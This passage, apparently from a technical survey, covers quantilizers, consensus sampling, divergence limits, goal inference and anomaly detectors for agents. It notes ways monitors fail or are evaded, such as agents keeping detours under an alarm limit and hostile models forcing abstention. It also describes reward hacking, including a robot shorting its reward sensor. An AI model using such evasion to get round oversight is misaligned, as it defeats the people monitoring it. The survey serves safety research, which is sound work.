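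When a policy reveals only its choices, the operator can instead draw *k* samples from the base and let the policy pick one. If the policy can only propose actions, the operator executes the proposal when it matches a sample and otherwise executes the first sample. Either way, the executed action is one of the *k* samples, so no action becomes more than *k* times as likely as under the base. Matching is useful when there are few actions, but a long text will almost never match a sample word for word, so the policy would have effectively no influence.

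### Trusting a group of models

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method that is related to the cap but needs no designated base. It assumes that a designer has several models, at least *s* of which are safe, but does not know which ones. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and looks up each model's probability of producing that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of them all. After *R* rejections, it abstains.

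An output that only one model is likely to produce seldom passes this test. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models, for every possible definition of an unsafe output. They developed the method for harms that no inspection can find, such as a message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. The model that hid the message assigns the picture a much higher probability than the other models do.

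In the trading example, we can run the algorithm with the base and the policy as its two models, *s* = 1 and *R* = 10. In each round, it outputs each plan with the lower of the two models' probabilities for that plan. These are 0.1, 0.1, 0.049 and 0.001, which sum to 0.25. The algorithm therefore abstains with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%, and causes a crash with probability about 0.4%. It achieves this without information about which model is trustworthy. However, with *s* = 1, a hostile model can force it to abstain every time by giving zero probability to every plan the other model might output.

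Abstaining is often safer than a refill from the base, but it leaves the task undone. Kalai and colleagues say a crucial limitation is that even harmless language models may overlap very little, since two good answers to the same question can use different words. Their bound also covers only one prompt at a time, not harms that arise over several interactions. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), proposes recording acceptance probabilities after failed rounds to identify unsafe models and exclude them from the group's decision.

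### Limits on the average departure

Developers who fine-tune language models usually limit the departure from a base policy by subtracting a penalty for the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(π(*a*)/D(*a*)) over the policy's own actions. CPO also uses the KL divergence to limit each update. Another measure, the chi-squared divergence, is the average of (π(*a*)/D(*a*))² over the base policy's actions, minus 1. Both measures are averages, while a quantilizer limits the largest ratio, and this makes a large difference for rare disasters.

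To compare them fairly, we can set each limit just high enough to admit every policy that meets a cap of 10. The limits are then ln 10 (about 2.3) for KL divergence and 9 for chi-squared divergence. The table gives the highest probability a disaster can have under each constraint.

| Limit | Base risk of one in a thousand | Base risk of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| No action more than 10 times as likely | 1% | 0.001% |
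| Chi-squared divergence at most 9 | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| KL divergence at most ln 10 | 43% | 20% |

The KL divergence uses a logarithm, so it rises slowly even when a policy makes an action a hundred thousand times as likely. The chi-squared divergence squares the ratio, so it rises much faster, but limiting it still allows a risk 3,000 times the base risk in the last column. All three limits can hold without any knowledge of the policy's objective.

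A KL *penalty* is weaker still, because its effect depends on the size of the utilities. The policy that maximises expected utility minus β times the KL divergence gives each action a probability proportional to D(*a*) × exp(utility/β). In the trading example with β = 10, this policy causes a crash 94% of the time. If the estimated profit from a crash were 50 instead of 100, it would cause one about 10% of the time. The quantilizer causes a crash 1% of the time in both cases, because the ranking is the same. With a penalty, the utility function therefore affects safety as well as usefulness, and an overestimated utility is the kind of error that quantilizers are meant to withstand.

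Some mixtures of imitation and optimisation give no bound on hidden harm. The forum post *when to use quantilization* notes that an agent maximising a weighted sum of utility and an action's log-probability tends to settle on one fixed action. If the range of actions is continuous, any single action has a base probability of zero, so all the hidden harm might lie in the chosen action.

### When some of the rewards are wrong

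*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies quantilization to an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Regret is the shortfall in true reward against the best policy. The paper first proves that without any assumption about the errors, no agent can reduce its worst-case regret below half of the maximum.

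Their quantilising agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. Suppose that at most *c* of *N* states are corrupt. With the best choice of δ, the agent's long-run regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(*c*/*N*))²,

on a scale where the highest reward is 1. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06. The 1/*q* bound explains most of it. The agent chooses among at least the top 3.2% of states, so it hits a corrupt one with probability of at most 0.1/3.2, or about 3.2%. Settling for a slightly lower reward than the maximum costs it about another 3.2%.

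The theorem assumes that the agent can reach and stay in every state, and that high rewards are common. For example, at least half the states must have a reward of 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth must have a reward of 0.9 or more. A more general version drops these assumptions, but Everitt and colleagues say that its bound may be much weaker and that the agent it describes is unsuitable for practical use.

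The simple agent was tested in a small gridworld with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Goal tiles were worth 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.049 |
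| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.765 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile. Its softmax version, which chooses more at random, also spent most of its time there, so randomness alone was not enough. The quantilising agent did far better on average but was unreliable, with standard deviations of up to 0.45, as expected when an agent commits to one randomly chosen tile. High rewards were rare in all these grids, so the theorem does not apply to them.

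Carey's tests used human demonstrations as the base. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate only the best-scoring fraction of recorded games, and Carey compared them with a network that imitated all the games and with agents trained to maximise the score. Each score was a poor proxy for the real task. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to move forward but earned reward for leaning forward, and the maximising agent leaned until it fell over. In Video Pinball, the maximising agent trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely.

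The quantilizers outperformed the maximising agents on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better in Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Video Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the theory. Part of the reason for the weaker results may be that a network trained on a few hundred games only approximates the distribution that the theorem is about. For these tasks, most of the protection came from imitating people, and selecting the best games added little.

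### Can the base be trusted?

Every bound in this section multiplies the base distribution's risk, so that risk must be tiny, which is hard to demonstrate. After three million harmless samples, one can be 95% confident that it is below one in a million. With *q* = 0.01, the bound on the quantilizer's risk is then one in ten thousand. After a thousand harmless samples, the bound at the same confidence is 30%.

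A uniform distribution over all possible actions is easy to write down, but it is no substitute for human behaviour as a quantilizer's base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform base among the decision rules it analyses for power-seeking. If the agent has a great deal of power in most possible outcomes, a uniform base makes power-seeking typical.

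A language model trained on human text is a more promising source. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting it to continue as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. The output may still come from a character who mistakenly believes he is good. As *q* shrinks, the quantilizer also selects more from outputs that the model rarely produces, and these might include the plans of a deceptive AI that pretends to be a brilliant scientist. A reply to the post argues that quantilizers should be compared with agents that do not start from human behaviour, because their purpose is to be safer than those agents. It still describes an unsafe training distribution as a more important weakness than the loss of safety from selection.

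Once the base risk is known, the smallest acceptable *q* is the base risk divided by the highest acceptable risk. But this value may be too large for the task. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 produces plans that rank among the best 1% of human plans, and needs about a hundred samples for each. If only one human plan in a billion would solve the problem, *q* has to be around one in a billion, and then a base risk of one in a million gives no useful bound on the quantilizer's risk. The method therefore suits tasks that a good expert could do when performing well.

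A quantilizer's guarantee is weak for harms that are already common in the base. If human drivers break the speed limit 30% of the time, a quantilizer that ranks plans by travel time may do it every time. A shield can remove harms that the designer knows about from the base before the quantilizer starts. Removing 30% of the base makes the remaining actions at most 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as likely. With *q* = 0.1, the maximum factor by which any other harm can become more likely than in the original base therefore rises from 10 to about 14.3. The quantilizer is then needed for rare harms that nobody listed, where its guarantee is more useful.

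The guarantee is also relative to the imitating network rather than the people it imitates. In an unfamiliar situation, a person might take a disastrous action once in a million times and the network once in a thousand. With *q* = 0.01, the guarantee then permits a risk of up to 10% instead of 0.01%. More demonstrations help only if they include such situations. The agent could hand over to a person in unusual situations, but this needs a separate alarm that recognises them reliably. According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers also behave poorly where even ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

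A quantilizer might hand its task to an agent that does not quantilize. Building a maximiser is an effective way to get a high score, and the quantilization rule does not bind the agents a quantilizer builds. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. That depends on whom the base imitates, since many software engineers would respond to a task by training an optimiser, but few accountants would. If the base imitates engineers, the 1/*q* bound still holds as long as harm includes everything the successor does. The base's own risk must then include the harm done by every optimiser its engineers would have built. That risk is hard to estimate from past behaviour because the optimisers they build keep becoming more capable.

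## Detecting anomalies by inferring the agent's goal

A quantilizer that hands over to a person in unusual situations needs an alarm to recognise those situations. One way to build an alarm is to infer what the agent is trying to achieve. *Detecting inexplicable behaviour* (Dee and Hogg, 2004) applies this idea to videos of pedestrians. The system models the goals and obstacles in a scene and checks whether a person's path makes sense as a way of walking to one of those goals. This check does not depend on how common the path is. Someone who walks round a newly parked van may take a path that nobody has taken before, but the path is easy to explain.

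Detectors of this kind usually work in four steps:

1. List the goals the agent might have, including the intended one.
2. Assume that the agent pursues its goal roughly rationally, so it tends to choose cheap routes over expensive ones.
3. Score each goal by how well it explains the observed behaviour.
4. Raise an alarm if the intended goal explains the behaviour badly, or if another goal explains it much better.

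The observer doesn't need access to the agent's reward function or scores, but has to supply a list of goals and an assumption about the agent's rationality.

### Scoring goals by extra cost

Suppose a delivery robot moves on a grid, one cell at a time. Goal A is several cells north and east of the start, and goal B is due north. The robot takes two steps east. These steps are part of a shortest route to A, so their extra cost is 0. On the way to B they add four steps, two out and two back. A simple rule gives each goal a probability proportional to

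prior probability × exp(−β × extra cost),

where β measures rationality, or how strongly the agent avoids unnecessary costs. With equal priors and β = 1, the scores are 1 for A and e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018 for B, so A has a probability of 0.98. With β = 0.1 it would be only 0.60, so the result depends on the assumed rationality as well as on the robot's steps.

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, use a slightly different comparison. For each goal G, a planning program finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed steps O and the cheapest plan that does not. The difference is

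Δ(G) = cost of G with O − cost of G without O,

and the probability of observing O if the agent has goal G is 1/(1 + exp(βΔ(G))).

In the robot example, Δ is 0 for A and 4 for B, which gives A a probability of 0.965. If A were due east, any route that avoided the two observed steps would be two steps longer, so Δ(A) would be −2 and A's probability would rise to 0.98. Ramírez and Geffner's rule therefore treats a goal that requires the observed steps as a better explanation than one that only permits them. The simple rule does not distinguish the two cases, because the extra cost of the steps is 0 in both.

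They tested the method on six kinds of problem, including working out which servers a hacker was attacking and why. In each test, the program received a sample of actions from a hidden plan to reach one of the listed goals. With an exact planner and half of the actions, the true goal was always among the top-ranked ones. With a tenth of the actions, it was among them in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of problem. In a puzzle about stacking lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, an average of six words shared the top rank when the program received a tenth of the actions. The exact planner took an average of about 20 to 35 minutes per puzzle, depending on how many actions it received. A faster planner took less than a minute, but even with half of the actions, it ranked the true word at the top only 54% of the time.

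The agents in these tests always had a goal from the list, so the results do not show how often an alarm would be wrong. Another of Ramírez and Geffner's examples suggests that a false alarm could last for some time. An agent on an 11 × 11 grid takes an indirect route to goal E. Up to step 3, the most likely goals are A, B and C. After step 7 they are C and D, and E stands out only after step 11. An operator who had sent the agent to E and compared the goals' probabilities would have received a false alarm for much of the walk.

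### Comparing goals is not enough

If the operator sent the robot to B, its two steps east should raise an alarm, because they fit A much better. If the robot instead takes two steps west, it adds four steps to the route to either goal, so A and B remain equally likely. The steps fit neither goal well, but the probabilities only compare the goals with each other, because they must add up to 1. To detect this case, the operator needs a separate limit on extra steps to the intended goal, such as three.

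The limit has to be high enough to allow legitimate detours. If a closed door is missing from the observer's map, the robot's route around it looks like wasted movement. A more accurate map would prevent this false alarm. Raising the limit could too, but it would also hide some real deviations.

An agent can pursue some harmful goals without deviating from the best route to its assigned goal. For example, a drone could follow the shortest delivery route and photograph every garden beneath it. An observer that only measures distance would find no detour, so the flight would look exactly like a delivery. An agent that knows the limit on extra distance could also keep each detour just below it.

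### Learning a reward from recorded behaviour

Often there is no list of goals, but there are records of normal behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from such records. Oh and Iyengar (2019), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, believe they were the first to use it for anomaly detection. They assume that

probability of a trajectory ∝ exp(total reward of the trajectory).

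A neural network represents the reward. Training raises the reward of the recorded trajectories relative to trajectories that a second network generates. The reward network has ten outputs, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Their average is the estimated reward, and their spread indicates how uncertain that estimate is.

To score a new observation, the detector takes its reward, subtracts the average reward over all observations, and divides by the standard deviation. In the tests, a score of −2 or below counted as an anomaly. A second version of the detector also required the ten outputs to agree reasonably well.

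Oh and Iyengar used two public collections of GPS data. From one, they chose ten people and learned a reward for each. For anomalies, they inserted other people's trips and labelled a few odd detours by hand. The other collection contained more than a million taxi trips in Porto, and they learned one reward for all the drivers. They counted trips of more than 50 minutes as anomalies, but cut off the ends so that length alone would not reveal them.

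The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of anomalies found). A perfect detector scores 1. The first four methods do not attribute a goal to the traveller.

| Method | Personal trips, 10% anomalies | Taxi trips |
|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.245 | 0.481 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.263 | 0.482 |
| Feed-forward autoencoder | 0.274 | 0.652 |
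| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.312 | 0.678 |
| Inferred reward | 0.458 | 0.702 |
| Inferred reward, with uncertainty | 0.495 | 0.680 |

The inferred reward was clearly better on personal trips, but barely better on taxi trips. Even on personal trips, about two thirds of the better version's alarms were false. When only 5% of the trips were anomalies, more than four fifths of the alarms were false.

These anomalies are also weak stand-ins for a change of goal. Another person's commute is unfamiliar, but a long taxi ride across town serves the same goal as a short one. The tests therefore mainly measure how well the detector recognises unfamiliar trips. It can do this without finding anyone's real goal, partly because a trajectory with a low total reward is improbable by definition under the model. The "reward" can therefore measure how common a trip is, even if the traveller is not pursuing that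 reward.

*Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bastola, Pesé and colleagues, 2025) combines an inferred reward with examples of accidents. Its system, TRAP, learns the reward from simulated drives ranked by how much random noise disturbed the driver. A small language model adapted to driving data then learns to predict from the car's observations, actions and estimated rewards whether the drive will end in a crash or off the road.

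TRAP was tested on more than 14,000 simulated drives, labelled using rules for behaviour such as tailgating, zigzagging and sudden braking. It had an F1 score of 0.822. The best of the other methods, isolation forest, attributes no goal to the driver and scored 0.688. The reported figures imply that about 44% of the drives were anomalous, so a detector that flagged every drive would have scored about 0.61. With simulated sensor noise, isolation forest was sometimes slightly better than TRAP.

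Bastola and colleagues also rebuilt Oh and Iyengar's detector and tested it on the same drives. It scored 0.411 and classified only 27% of the drives correctly, which is worse than random guessing. The reconstruction, or the change from GPS tracks to laser distance readings, may partly explain this. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that an inferred reward works well in new settings. TRAP's success does not remove that doubt, because its classifier also learned from examples of crashes.

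### Many rewards for one policy

A detector that reports an agent's goal needs more than a good prediction of its behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set usually has many members, even without constant rewards, which fit every policy. For example, a robot that walks to the right end of a corridor may be trying to reach a charger there or to get away from a camera at the left end.

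The problem is worse if the agent may be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. An agent that always goes right has at least three such descriptions:

| Reward for going right | Reward for going left | Planner |
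|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | takes the action with the highest reward |
| −1 | 0 | takes the action with the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | ignores the reward and always goes right |

All three predict the same action in every situation, so no further observation of the agent can distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. A planner that ignores its input and always returns the given policy is enough to prove this.

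Preferring simple descriptions does not rule out these odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A short program can construct each of the three descriptions from the policy itself, so they are all close to the simplest possible. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length, so a simplicity rule cannot distinguish an agent that wants something from one that wants the opposite and always chooses badly. A realistic account of a person's wishes and biases is probably longer than any of the three, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. This last point is an informal argument about people, but the theorem applies to any policy.

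How much this matters depends on what the alarm is meant to detect. An alarm that sounds when the agent goes left works equally well under all three descriptions, but if the alarm is meant to detect a harmful goal, the choice of description determines whether it sounds.

### What narrows the set

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, does not change which behaviour is best. An observer can resolve other ambiguities by watching the agent in several environments. If someone moves the charger to the left-hand end of the corridor, next to the camera, a robot whose goal is to charge will go left, and one whose goal is to avoid the camera will still go right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showing that an observer can resolve this kind of ambiguity by watching optimal behaviour in a class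 of environments that covers all possible dynamics.

Watching more environments does not help with unknown irrationality, but limits on irrationality do. Suppose the agent is noisily rational, so that

probability of right / probability of left = exp(β × (value of right − value of left)).

If the agent goes right 88% of the time, β times the difference in value is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. An observer who knows that β is 1 can infer a difference of about 2, while one who knows only that β is between 0.5 and 2 can infer a difference between about 1 and 4. In the second case the reward is partially identifiable, meaning that the observations narrow it to a range instead of a single value. That range may be enough for an alarm, since the agent prefers going right at every value in it. If β could also be negative, as for an agent that prefers low rewards, the observer could no longer tell which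 direction has the higher reward.

Knowing the environment's dynamics helps the observer infer rewards from these values, but does not determine them uniquely. For example, a robot rewarded a little for each step towards the charger can rank actions the same way as one rewarded only on arrival.

Armstrong and Mindermann call limits on irrationality "normative assumptions", because observation alone cannot justify them. A wrong assumption can make the detector infer the wrong goal. If a faulty wheel keeps pulling a robot to the right, a detector that models all errors as random will treat the repeated mistake as a preference.

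Developers have more evidence about a trained agent's goal than they would about a person's. They know how the agent was trained and can run it in thousands of environments, as Brown and Young did with their maze agents. But these tests reveal the agent's goal only if it pursues the same goal afterwards.

### Checking whether there is a goal at all

Goal inference can assign a high probability to one goal even when the agent has none. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a very long corridor and tosses a coin to choose the direction of each step. The listed goals are the two ends, and every step away from a goal makes the total path to it 2 steps longer. After 54 steps to the right and 46 to the left, the path to the right-hand end is 92 steps longer than it needed to be, and the path to the left-hand end is 108 steps longer. With β = 1, the simple rule from the robot example favours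 the right-hand end by e¹⁶ to 1, or about nine million to one.

In 92% of such random walks, the numbers of steps to the right and left differ after 100 steps, and the rule then gives one goal a probability of at least 98%. More data usually raises the probability of the false conclusion, because the expected gap between the two numbers grows with the length of the walk.

The remedy is to include "no goal" among the explanations. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) does this by describing a system either as a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs, or as an agent, which is described by the function it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description from behaviour alone. The paper illustrates the method with the movements of an object in a toy grid world.

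In the corridor, the coin-tosser goes right half the time, while a noisily rational agent with β = 1 would take 88% of its steps towards its goal. The 100 observed steps are about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as likely for the coin-tosser as for an agent heading for the right-hand end. A detector that made this comparison first would reject the right-hand end as the goal, although the simple rule gave it odds of nine million to one.

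*Measuring Goal-Directedness* replaces this choice between two descriptions with a score called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better a model of a noisily rational agent pursuing a goal predicts the system's actions than uniform guessing does, using the degree of rationality that fits best. For an agent that always goes right, the model predicts every step with certainty, and the gain is ln 2, or 0.69, per step. For the coin-tosser's 100 steps, the best-fitting model goes right 54% of the time, and the gain is only about 0.003 per step. The method works for a single utility function or a class of them, but the experiments covered only small MDPs.

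For deterministic policies, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* compares two ways of drawing a policy by dividing the policy's probability under the more goal-directed way by its probability under the less goal-directed one. Suppose an agent can go left or right in each of a corridor's ten cells. Choosing an action at random in each cell produces "always right" with probability 1/1,024. Choosing one end at random as the goal and walking straight to it produces the same policy with probability 1/2, so the ratio is 512. A policy that alternates between right and left from cell to cell has a ratio of 0, because the second procedure never produces it. The ratio depends on which goals that procedure can choose, so this test still needs a list of candidate goals.

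A language model that fails to reach a goal may lack the ability or may not be trying. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by first measuring a model's capabilities on subtasks, then measuring how fully the model uses them on four main tasks that require information gathering, mental effort and carrying out a plan. By this measure, a weak model that uses all its capabilities is more goal-directed than a strong one that stops early. But the experimenters set the goal, so a low score does not show whether the model was pursuing a different goal or none.

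*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a language-model agent's moves in a grid world with optimal policies, and also examined the model's internal representations for information about the grid. The agent's performance depended on the difficulty of the task, but changed little when the grid was altered in ways that kept the difficulty the same. The model had a coarse internal map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and its moves were broadly consistent with this map. A move that is wrong on the real grid can therefore be reasonable on the agent's map, and an observer who scored it against the real grid might infer the wrong goal.

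Arghal and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests alone are not enough to characterise how agents pursue their objectives. Examining an agent's internals requires access to its network, which an outside observer of a closed system lacks. Such an observer can still measure how well any goal predicts the agent's actions. If no goal predicts them better than chance, a mismatch between the actions and the intended goal is not evidence that the agent has adopted a different goal.

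## Detecting anomalies from behaviour alone

An observer who finds no goal behind an agent's actions can still compare them with how the agent usually acts. Behaviour-level anomaly detectors do this by raising an alarm when behaviour differs statistically from recorded normal runs. Building one takes five steps:

1. Record runs in which the agent behaved normally.
2. Choose the features to measure.
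3. Turn the features into a score for each time step, with higher scores for more unusual behaviour.
4. Set a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm.
5. Decide how to respond, for example by stopping the agent, switching to a backup controller or calling a person.

The features determine which anomalies a detector can detect. If a robot normally moves at 1 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, a detector that measures deviations from normal speed in standard deviations gives 1.4 m/s a score of 4. Another kind of detector learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and uses the prediction error as its score. This can reveal a car's worn brake even at ordinary speeds, because the car slows down less than the model predicts. If a policy samples its actions from a probability distribution, a detector can also draw many actions for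 the same situation and measure how much they vary.

### A threshold that limits false alarms

Suppose 1% of normal steps score above the threshold, independently of each other. In a run of 500 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Designers therefore often base the threshold on the highest score in each run, as in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026).

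Conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting such thresholds, works by ranking runs. Suppose there are 99 normal runs, and the threshold is the 95th lowest of their highest scores. A new normal run raises a false alarm only if it ranks among the top five of all 100 runs. If the new run resembles the recorded ones, every rank is equally likely, so the probability is 5%. In general, with *n* recorded runs and a target false-alarm rate of δ, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where

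*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

The number of runs limits how low a false-alarm rate the method can guarantee. With ten runs, even a threshold at the highest recorded score guarantees only a rate of at most 1/11, or about 9%.

The guarantee does not cover the share of failures that the detector catches. A detector that scored runs at random would also have a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it would catch only 5% of failures. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, points out that a guarantee about detecting failures would need data from failed runs.

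The false-alarm guarantee also assumes that conditions stay the same. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors or a change in the operator's behaviour can invalidate the guarantee. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, saw the effect of changed conditions on real robots. In one test, a robot that had learned to wipe up spills with white and grey towels had to use a green one. When thresholds were set using only familiar conditions, most detectors did worse in new ones, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Setting thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions helped, but required collecting those runs first.

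### Nine faults in a simulated lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a reinforcement-learning agent that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. It fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs, then introduced one of nine faults a third of the way through each test run, with 20 test runs per fault.

For each fault, the table shows the detector that best separated faulty from normal steps. Its AUROC is the probability that a faulty step scores higher than a normal step from the same part of a run, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The next column gives the share of normal steps the detector would flag with its threshold set to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delay uses the detector's preset threshold. A run with no alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps, the number remaining after the fault began.

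| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Normal steps flagged | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | recent patterns | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 steps |
| Sensor readings drop to zero | recent patterns | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 steps |
| Some readings shuffled in time | recent patterns | 0.999 | 0% | 0 steps |
| Readings shift to a new range | density of normal states | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 steps |
| Engine control sticks | density of normal states | 0.919 | 51% | 45 steps |
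| Every movement is exaggerated | dynamics model | 0.927 | 17% | 297 steps |
| Movements gradually become exaggerated | dynamics model | 0.869 | 49% | 326 steps |
| Readings arrive late | dynamics model | 0.697 | 85% | 323 steps |
| Movement changes only when the main engine fires | dynamics model | 0.636 | 88% | 334 steps |

Corrupted readings were easy to detect, but changes in the physics were harder. The dynamics model was best at ranking steps with changed physics above normal ones, but its threshold was preset to the highest score on held-out normal data, so its alarms came very late or not at all. When every movement was exaggerated, the detector based on recent patterns ranked the steps almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.899, and raised the alarm after only 27 steps.

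One detector, which measured how quickly similar trajectories diverge, had an average AUROC of 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared steps after the fault with earlier steps. But its scores also rose towards the end of normal runs, and its AUROC fell to 0.539 when they compared steps from the same part of a run. All these results come from one policy in one environment, so the ranking of detectors may not hold elsewhere.

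### Learned robot policies

Recent tests on robots mostly use policies that learned by imitating demonstrations, without a reward. Many of these policies plan several actions ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again. Agia's consistency detector samples a batch of plans each time and measures how much the overlapping parts of successive batches differ. It adds up these differences, so a policy that alternates between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right soon gets a high score. In 20 real-world attempts to push a chair into place, ten of which failed, the detector caught eight of the failures and raised one false alarm.

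Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, predict failure by combining unfamiliar observations with high uncertainty in the policy's sampled actions. Unfamiliar observations alone are a poor sign of failure, because a policy can often cope with them. The table gives averages over five tasks, three simulated and two real. The detectors learned only from successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and ten for each real one.

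| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Average time of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, conformal threshold | 72% | 84% | 47% of the maximum run length |
| Both signals, separate threshold for each time step | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Either signal, separate threshold for each time step | 100% | 5% | 2% |

Römer and colleagues prefer the version in the middle row for its balance of accuracy and speed, but their false-alarm guarantee does not cover its threshold. The guarantee applies to the version in the top row, but only under familiar conditions, and the tests also included successful runs under unfamiliar conditions. The version in the bottom row flags almost every run immediately, so its fast alarms are worthless.

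Xu and colleagues report about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm. These figures are for the best of several detectors in each case, so an operator choosing one in advance would probably do worse. Researchers also tend to rank their own detectors first. The score that Xu and colleagues recommend averaged 69% in tests by Römer and colleagues, whose own method averaged 78%. Agia measured 96% accuracy for the consistency detector on a simulated box-closing task, but in Xu and colleagues' simulations it usually raised the alarm only after a successful run would have ended.

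### Action sequences of language-model agents

The same approach works for software agents, with tool calls in place of movements. *TraceAegis* (2025) attributes anomalies in a language-model agent's behaviour to user requests outside the agent's intended scope and to tool outputs, which an attacker may have manipulated.

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a small network to recognise both malformed plans and plans that do not fit the task. On test sets with equal numbers of normal and anomalous sequences, its F1 score was 0.88 to 0.94. Standard detectors scored at most 0.69, barely above the 0.67 from flagging every sequence. On test sets with unequal numbers, the network caught 86% to 92% of anomalies, but this figure does not count false alarms. Each check takes 32 milliseconds, 17 to 27 times faster than having a language model judge the sequence.

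*TrajAD* (2026) instead trains a detector on both good and bad sequences. It makes the bad ones by altering a step in a good sequence and letting the agent continue from there. The detector can locate the faulty step and stop the agent before the next one. General-purpose language models struggled with this task. However, artificial errors may differ from those an agent makes in use.

### When bad runs are rare

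Suppose one run in 10,000 is bad, and a detector catches 95% of bad runs and raises false alarms in 1% of normal ones. In 10,000 runs it will raise an average of 0.95 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.94%,

or fewer than 1 in 100. Catching every bad run would raise this share only to 0.99%, because nearly all the alarms come from the much larger number of normal runs.

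This problem is hard to see in tests with many failures. In the chair-pushing test, a version of Agia's system with an additional detector caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm, so 10 of its 11 alarms were real. If the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same but only one run in 10,000 failed, about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

A detector that catches 95% of bad runs would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,500 for half its alarms to be real. A conformal threshold can guarantee that rate only with at least 10,500 recorded normal runs, far more than the 10 to 50 in these robot studies.

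A second detector helps if its errors are independent of the first's. If both detectors were like the one in the example and an alarm required both to agree, about 47% of alarms would be real. In practice, a change such as an unfamiliar towel may trigger both. Whether false alarms matter also depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person needs one minute to check each alarm, the original detector requires less than two hours of checking for each bad run it catches. The same detector may be unusable if each alarm stops a factory.

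### The same cases with goal inference

Behaviour-level and goal-based detectors often disagree about the same run:

| Case | Behaviour-level detector | Goal-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| Competent agent pursues a wrong goal by familiar steps | usually silent | alarm |
| Agent takes a harmless new route to the right goal | often a false alarm | silent if its map is correct |
| Sensor breaks | alarm if the readings or movements become unusual | alarm only if the agent goes off course |
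| Policy has no coherent goal | alarm only if this is new | may infer a false goal |

A delivery robot that regularly visits both A and B might go to the wrong one, taking its usual route to A when its task is to go to B. Every movement matches the records, so a detector that measures only movement raises no alarm. A goal-based detector does raise an alarm, because the route fits A much better than B.

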